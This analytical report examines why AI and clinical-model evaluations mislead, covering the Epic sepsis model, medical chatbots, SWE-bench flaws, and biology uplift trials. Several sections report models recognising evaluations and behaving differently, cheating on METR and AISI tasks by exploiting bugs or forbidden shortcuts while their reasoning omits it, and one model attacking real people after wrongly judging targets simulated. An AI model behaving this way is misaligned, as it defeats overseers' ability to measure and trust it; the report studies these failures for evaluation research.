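A test with no failures limits only the estimated failure rate for the kinds of use it covers. Suppose that 1% of uses are long conversations, which the test left out, and that the model fails in 5% of them. In 10 million uses, it will fail in 5,000 long conversations, and adding a million more single-message items to the test would not reveal the problem. This gap is common. Of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined, 68% test only isolated messages. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* says that ordinary evaluations may correlate poorly with behaviour after release, partly because their coverage is incomplete and their prompts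 are unrepresentative. It adds that a new model can misbehave in new ways, which tests written for older models may not cover.

Other evidence can justify expecting a failure rate below the 0.75% limit. If the last five versions of a model each failed about once in 100,000 uses and the new version differs little from them, its failure rate is unlikely to be near 0.75%. But that conclusion comes from the earlier versions' record in use, and the 400 clean trials add little.

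### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites estimates that each hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

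Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside validation of the Epic model, which was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations of the first version at different hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the highest figure could have badly overestimated how well the model worked for its own patients.

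*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons why the company's own validation differed from outside ones. The model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by following their suspicions instead of warning them. The model's developers also compared its predictions with labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis. As with the use of cost to represent medical need, a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed the fault.

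Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases it was scored on.

| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
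| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, which suggests that outside criticism can lead to better products. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than expected.

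The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. At the University of Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest gives advance warning of only about 42% of the total. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the scores work when staff use them, but a buyer who read 60% as the share of all sepsis patients the hospital would catch in time would be too confident.

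None of these studies shows how many patients the model harmed. Staff also look for sepsis themselves and may catch a case that the model misses. A missed case does harm if staff have come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is well.

### Chatbots that pass medical exams

The sepsis model's scores overstated how well it would predict. A chatbot's medical knowledge can be real and still not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

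Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

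When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

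The transcripts show where the knowledge got lost.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from users leaving out important information. It was missing from the user's first message in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. The larger loss came afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency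 care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on a standard benchmark did not reveal this problem. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

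Simulating the patients with a language model did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on this measure showed no relationship with real users' scores across the scenarios. For choosing a course of action, the relationship was positive but weak. A conversational test can therefore lack external validity if its simulated user communicates differently from a real one.

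On their own, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time, which suggests a simpler gap between answering exam questions and doing the whole task. A developer could have found this gap by testing the models on the whole task, without recruiting members of the public. Developers needed real users only to detect the further losses in conversation.

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or less clearly because of fear. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the experiment is weak evidence about how large the gap is at the end of 2026. It still provides strong evidence that people can fail to use a model successfully even when it scores high on exams. This supports the claim that tests miss failures, but the experiment doesn't show whether good scores reduce scrutiny, because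 nobody in it used an exam score to decide whether to release a chatbot.

### Tests that the model recognises

A test may also fail to predict how a model will behave in deployment because the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares this to a long-standing worry in psychology that people may behave differently when they know that someone is studying them or guess what the study is about.

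A safety test can become uninformative when models recognise it. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault, and that sound models pass the test 95% of the time and faulty ones 50% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 10% to 5.5%. If the faulty models recognise the test and behave well because of it, so that they also pass 95% of the time, the chance of a fault after a pass is still 10%, even though the scores look better than before.

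AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines leading models before their release. In one examination, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

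The 96% is a share of test runs, so every suspicion it counts was correct. It doesn't show how often the model would suspect a test during ordinary use. If the model suspected one just as often there, it could not use the suspicion to tell tests from ordinary use, and it might behave the same way in both. This figure illustrates why claims about strategic behaviour and evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures, which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask for in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

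Anthropic uses a stricter measure. During an automated audit, an investigator examines the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A 43% rate could mean that the audit makes the model look much safer than it is, slightly safer, or less safe.

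Some of what looks like evaluation awareness is recognition of the prompt's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested whether open models could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones when they could no longer rely on layout. The best model's AUROC fell to 0.622, and two others fell from above chance to about chance (0.5). Testers could therefore prevent models like these from recognizing most evaluations by making test items look like ordinary messages. The result may not apply to much more capable models such as Mythos 5.2.

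### From voicing suspicion to behaving differently

The press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and "can alter their behaviour accordingly" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Neither statement gives the size of the effect, and experimental results on it conflict.

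A model's suspicion that it is being tested is easiest to study when the model voices it, because researchers can read the model's written reasoning or write part of it themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies with different results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced suspicion had little causal effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that models behaved more safely when they voiced suspicion, and that voicing it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. Both findings can be true if the effect varies between models and tests.

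Other researchers intervene inside the model. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less suspicion and behaved worse, as one would expect if suspicion had been making it behave well. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that the same intervention may also weaken refusal directly. In the models it examined, some neurons were involved in both awareness and refusal, so suppressing them does not show whether a model behaves worse because it no longer suspects a test or because it is less inclined to refuse.

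*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by two OpenAI researchers, examines how AI agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. It compares their decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so ordinary use was safer than the tests suggested. This is the opposite of what the false assurance argument predicts.

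The gap was largest for models that most often misstated what the evaluation was measuring. For instance, a model might mistake a test of whether it heeds warnings for a test of whether it can finish a difficult job, and continue despite the warnings. The results depended on how the model believed the tester would judge it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were in an evaluation, the results did not change significantly, but telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

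In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at an artificial task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Because the line also reveals what the benchmark measures, the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated objective matters. The experiment used only this task, and peralice calls the work tentative. If the effect is real, a benchmark whose prompt stated its purpose would have understated this model's rate of cheating by a factor of nearly five.

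A model's safety score can be distorted even when the model voices no suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without voicing any suspicion. Counting suspicious remarks can therefore underestimate the distortion. It can also overestimate it, because a model may remark on the test and then behave as usual.

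Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought the situation was not real. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluation awareness thus weakens a good result more than a bad one. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave badly when it does not suspect one. If a model does harm because it wrongly believes nothing is real, it may make the same mistake in deployment.

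### Whether good scores reduce scrutiny

The best available evidence that developers' accuracy figures reassure buyers is indirect. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. Hospitals may skip this step because the developers' figures reassure them, or because they lack the staff or data to do it. Wong and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons.

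Reassuring scores don't easily explain why some hospitals kept using Epic's model. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, years after outside researchers had reported its poor performance and nearly three years after Epic had released a better one. By then, the model's reported scores were no longer uniformly good. Cost, inertia or ignorance of the research are more likely reasons, and hospitals might have been just as slow to look for problems if Epic had never published a score.

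OpenAI's release of GPT-4o comes closer to what the argument describes, because expert testers had noticed something wrong and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to their unease. But this is only one decision, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI.

Incidents have also sometimes outweighed scores. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents of its own. Both companies kept looking for problems after the tests were over, or at least paid attention when something went wrong.

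An experiment to measure this effect directly would not be hard to design. Researchers could give reviewers a model with a known fault, show half the reviewers a high safety score and the other half no score, and count how many in each group found the fault within a day. Until someone runs this experiment with people who release and buy models, the size of the effect will remain a guess.

### The case for imperfect tests

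Defenders of current practice can argue that a test that misses some failures still finds others that would go undetected without it. A test of 400 requests has a 98% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1% of requests. A developer who skipped this test because it could miss rarer faults would release the common ones too. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly describe benchmark scores as useful evidence that needs careful interpretation.

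Failures in use can also improve tests. OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents with its long-task model, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is evidence of predictive validity, which few safety benchmarks have, though it comes from a company describing its own product. This approach also requires something to go wrong first, which is tolerable for small failures inside a company but not for catastrophic ones.

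A further reply is that no large developer relies on a score alone. *Predicting LLM safety before release* describes one alternative, in which OpenAI takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue from there. The prompts are therefore real and appear in roughly the proportions that users send them. This method can still miss rare failures, but it removes much of the difference between test and use, and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

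The reply is much weaker for everyone outside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, because users' conversations are private. A hospital, regulator or small firm may have little except the published scores, so they are the most exposed to false assurance, even if the developer isn't fooled. The other evidence can also mislead the developer, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did.

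### When a weak test is worse than none

Suppose that a model has a serious fault. Let *d* be the chance that the test reveals it, *r*₀ the chance that other checks would find it if there were no test, and *r*₁ the chance that they find it after the model has passed. Without the test, the fault reaches users with probability 1 − *r*₀. With the test, it does so with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*₁), assuming that the developer fixes whatever anyone finds. The test makes matters worse when

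*d* < (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

For example, other checks might find the fault 60% of the time without a test but only 30% of the time after a pass, because people relax. The test then has to find at least 43% of these faults to reduce the risk overall. If it finds 30%, the fault gets past both the test and the other checks 49% of the time, compared with 40% with no test. If it finds 60%, that figure falls to 28%.

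If a pass doesn't change what people do, *r*₁ equals *r*₀, and any test that sometimes finds a fault is better than none. Such a test is also better than none if nobody would have looked for faults otherwise, so a small company with no safety staff should run even a poor benchmark if it costs little. The danger is greatest where other checks are good and people might cut them back after a pass, which is more likely at a large hospital or laboratory than at a start-up.

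The formula assumes that the test and the other checks find faults independently, but in practice both may find the same obvious ones. If the 30% of faults that the test reveals are all among the 60% that careful reviewers would have found, and a pass halves the reviewers' success with the rest, the fault gets through 55% of the time. Passing a weak test that reveals only obvious faults is therefore a particularly bad reason to reduce scrutiny. Evaluation awareness can have an even larger effect, because if a fault appears only when the model does not classify its input as a likely test, *d* is close to zero and any reduction in scrutiny is a net loss.

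A good score can also do harm by leading an organisation to deploy a model it would otherwise have rejected. A health service might refuse to offer patients a chatbot without evidence that it works, then accept a high exam score as that evidence. In the randomised study by Bean and colleagues, people without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and were better at recognising what might be wrong. A health service that relied on those models' exam scores would have paid for a tool that left patients less well informed than a search engine did. Without the scores, it might have kept its money or asked for a trial with real users.

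## Capability tests that safety decisions depend on

A high exam score could mislead a health service into paying for a chatbot that doesn't help patients. On tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, a low score is reassuring. AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. A developer can release a model without those safeguards if its scores suggest that it is below the threshold. A test of programming or biology therefore becomes part of a safety decision, even though it measures only what the model can do.

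### Two errors with unequal costs

If a test understates a dangerous ability, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. Overstating the ability leads to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and can hinder legitimate users such as biology students. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

A simple rule shows how a developer might weigh these errors. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, *M* is the cost of missing it and *F* is the cost of a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when

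*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing the ability would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%. A test result that lowers this probability from 10% to 2% is informative, but it shouldn't change the decision. The harm of a false alarm includes the loss of trust, so a developer who ignores that loss will raise too many alarms.

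Which faults in a test matter most depends on the harm a wrong score would do. For someone choosing a coding assistant, contamination is a serious fault because it makes a model look better than it is. In a test of dangerous ability, contamination makes the model look more dangerous, which is usually the less harmful error. Marking correct work as wrong is more worrying in such a test because it can hide the ability.

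### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, contains both kinds of fault. In each problem, a model must fix a real program, given its code and a description of what is wrong. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check that the fix works and nothing else has broken.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) linked SWE-bench to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used to track that ability. The company was concerned that the benchmark understated it because some of the problems seemed impossible.

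OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems. Three developers examined each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. These figures imply that GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the discarded problems, so not all of them were impossible. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening was probably too strict.

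Poor tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. On an easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that connected it to the code. A developer who tested it only with the worst software would have badly underestimated what other people could do with it.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was at fault, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

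In one flawed problem, the model must change a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure so that it reads the labels that say what type of data each part of the program uses. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The problem's description never mentions that name, but the hidden tests try to load a function by it. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check whether its solution works.

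Tests that demanded unstated details of this kind affected 35.5% of the audited problems. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of these were impossible, a perfect programmer would score only 84%, three points above the best model at the time.

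OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the program had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, though the model may have solved some of them without relying on memorized answers.

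To check whether models had already seen the problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, but OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for leaks. This is good evidence that all three models had seen parts of the test, but it doesn't show how much their scores depended on memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

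### SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks the filter passed, so they could have missed some faults.

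If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some could be passed because their tests accepted incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Passing all of those tasks would still not account for the top score, so models must also have passed tasks with other faults, either by guessing an unstated requirement or by finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

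Strict tests lower scores, while weak tests, contamination and copying raise them. Suppose that a model can properly solve a share *a* of the tasks, that the tests reject a share *s* of its proper solutions, and that it passes a share *w* of the remaining tasks anyway. Its score is then

score = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The next table shows the result when *s* and *w* are both 20%.

| True ability, *a* | Score | Error in percentage points |
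|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | +16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | −16 |

The same faults exaggerate a weak model's ability and understate a strong one's. A benchmark could therefore seem accurate for years, then begin to understate ability as models approach a threshold. In practice *w* can also rise, because newer models may have seen more of the answers.

OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it doesn't identify any wrong decision that resulted from a SWE-bench score. SWE-bench was also never the company's only test of autonomy. The audits are strong evidence that two widely used capability scores were unreliable, but weaker evidence that anyone released a dangerous model because of them.

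### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Better tasks don't solve the problem if the model breaks the rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. In simplified form,

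P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

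METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
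| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The first is METR's standard method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is close to the result for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model looks either ordinary or far ahead of its rivals, depending on the scoring rule.

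For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if the tester leaves them out and 80% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks fall beyond it under the first rule and within it under the other two. Under all three rules, the tester still doesn't know how many of the five tasks the model could have solved honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs also discards evidence about the hardest tasks, and it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

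METR called none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because a threshold test is most needed for a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

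Even without cheating, time horizons show trends more reliably than they show a model's exact level. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide every model's horizon by 2.3.

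Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal gains in AI ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These problems matter little for judging whether AI is improving quickly, but they matter a great deal to a developer whose policy depends on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

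### Cheating in cyber evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in some runs, by going outside those limits or doing something the rules prohibited. One task was impossible because of a mistake, and a model's attempts at it reached beyond the test and set off a security alert, though they did no damage.

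More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which suggests that training has a large influence on cheating. The Institute used a language model to look for cheating in the records of each run. This monitor can miss cases, so the reported rates are minimum estimates.

Asking the models about their cheating could not replace checking for it. Their answers described it as wrong less than half the time, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other runs, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action anyway.

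AISI states that its staff manually review the transcripts behind all of its published capability results, so that cheating does not inflate them. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. The review is a good reason to trust AISI's scores more than unchecked ones, but it can't rule out cheating that reviewers missed. AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

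Preventing inflated scores does not prevent the more dangerous error of understating a model's ability. If a model takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly, and the reviewer marks the run as a failure, the score will be too low. An evaluator could close the shortcut and run the task again, but that takes time. METR's ordinary time-horizon evaluations already take at least one or two weeks, and AISI warns that faster releases could leave evaluators too little time for such checks.

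### Biology benchmarks and laboratory trials

The main question about a model's biological weapons risk is often how much it could help someone who lacks the necessary skills, which researchers call uplift. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). If knowledge was what novices lacked, they could become much more capable with help from a model that knew more than the experts.

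Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through a set of laboratory tasks without instruction. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, while the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks.

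| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models did not raise the completion rate, and both groups did much worse than anyone had expected. This is strong evidence that the models of 2025 did not enable a quarter of novices to do the work, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25-fold increase the forecasters had predicted.

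Other results suggest some benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than a planned one.

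Novices can benefit much more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares earlier studies of uplift. In one study of 57 novices, AI models made participants 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. That study measured correct answers and the laboratory trial measured finished work, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the computer-based result would expect far more uplift than the laboratory trial found.

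Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues found a similar problem. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models were also partly at fault. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial, concentrating on one task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate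 for the practical part was 41%, though people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The trial's result may therefore already be out of date. It is still good evidence that biology benchmarks overstated how much the 2025 models helped novices, but it can't show that later models are equally unhelpful.

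The trial did influence people who assess these risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Few benchmark scores are linked so clearly to a change in estimated risk.

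### When a test can no longer rule an ability out

Biology benchmarks used to be good at ruling out danger, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to guide a novice through difficult practical work. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since a model can answer the questions and still be of little help in a laboratory. Once models outperform experts, their scores are therefore not enough to tell whether they are dangerous.

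Leading models had also outgrown the older public cybersecurity benchmarks by July 2026, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). David Slater, a co-founder of a company that uses AI to test clients' defences, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but it fits the wider pattern. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models.

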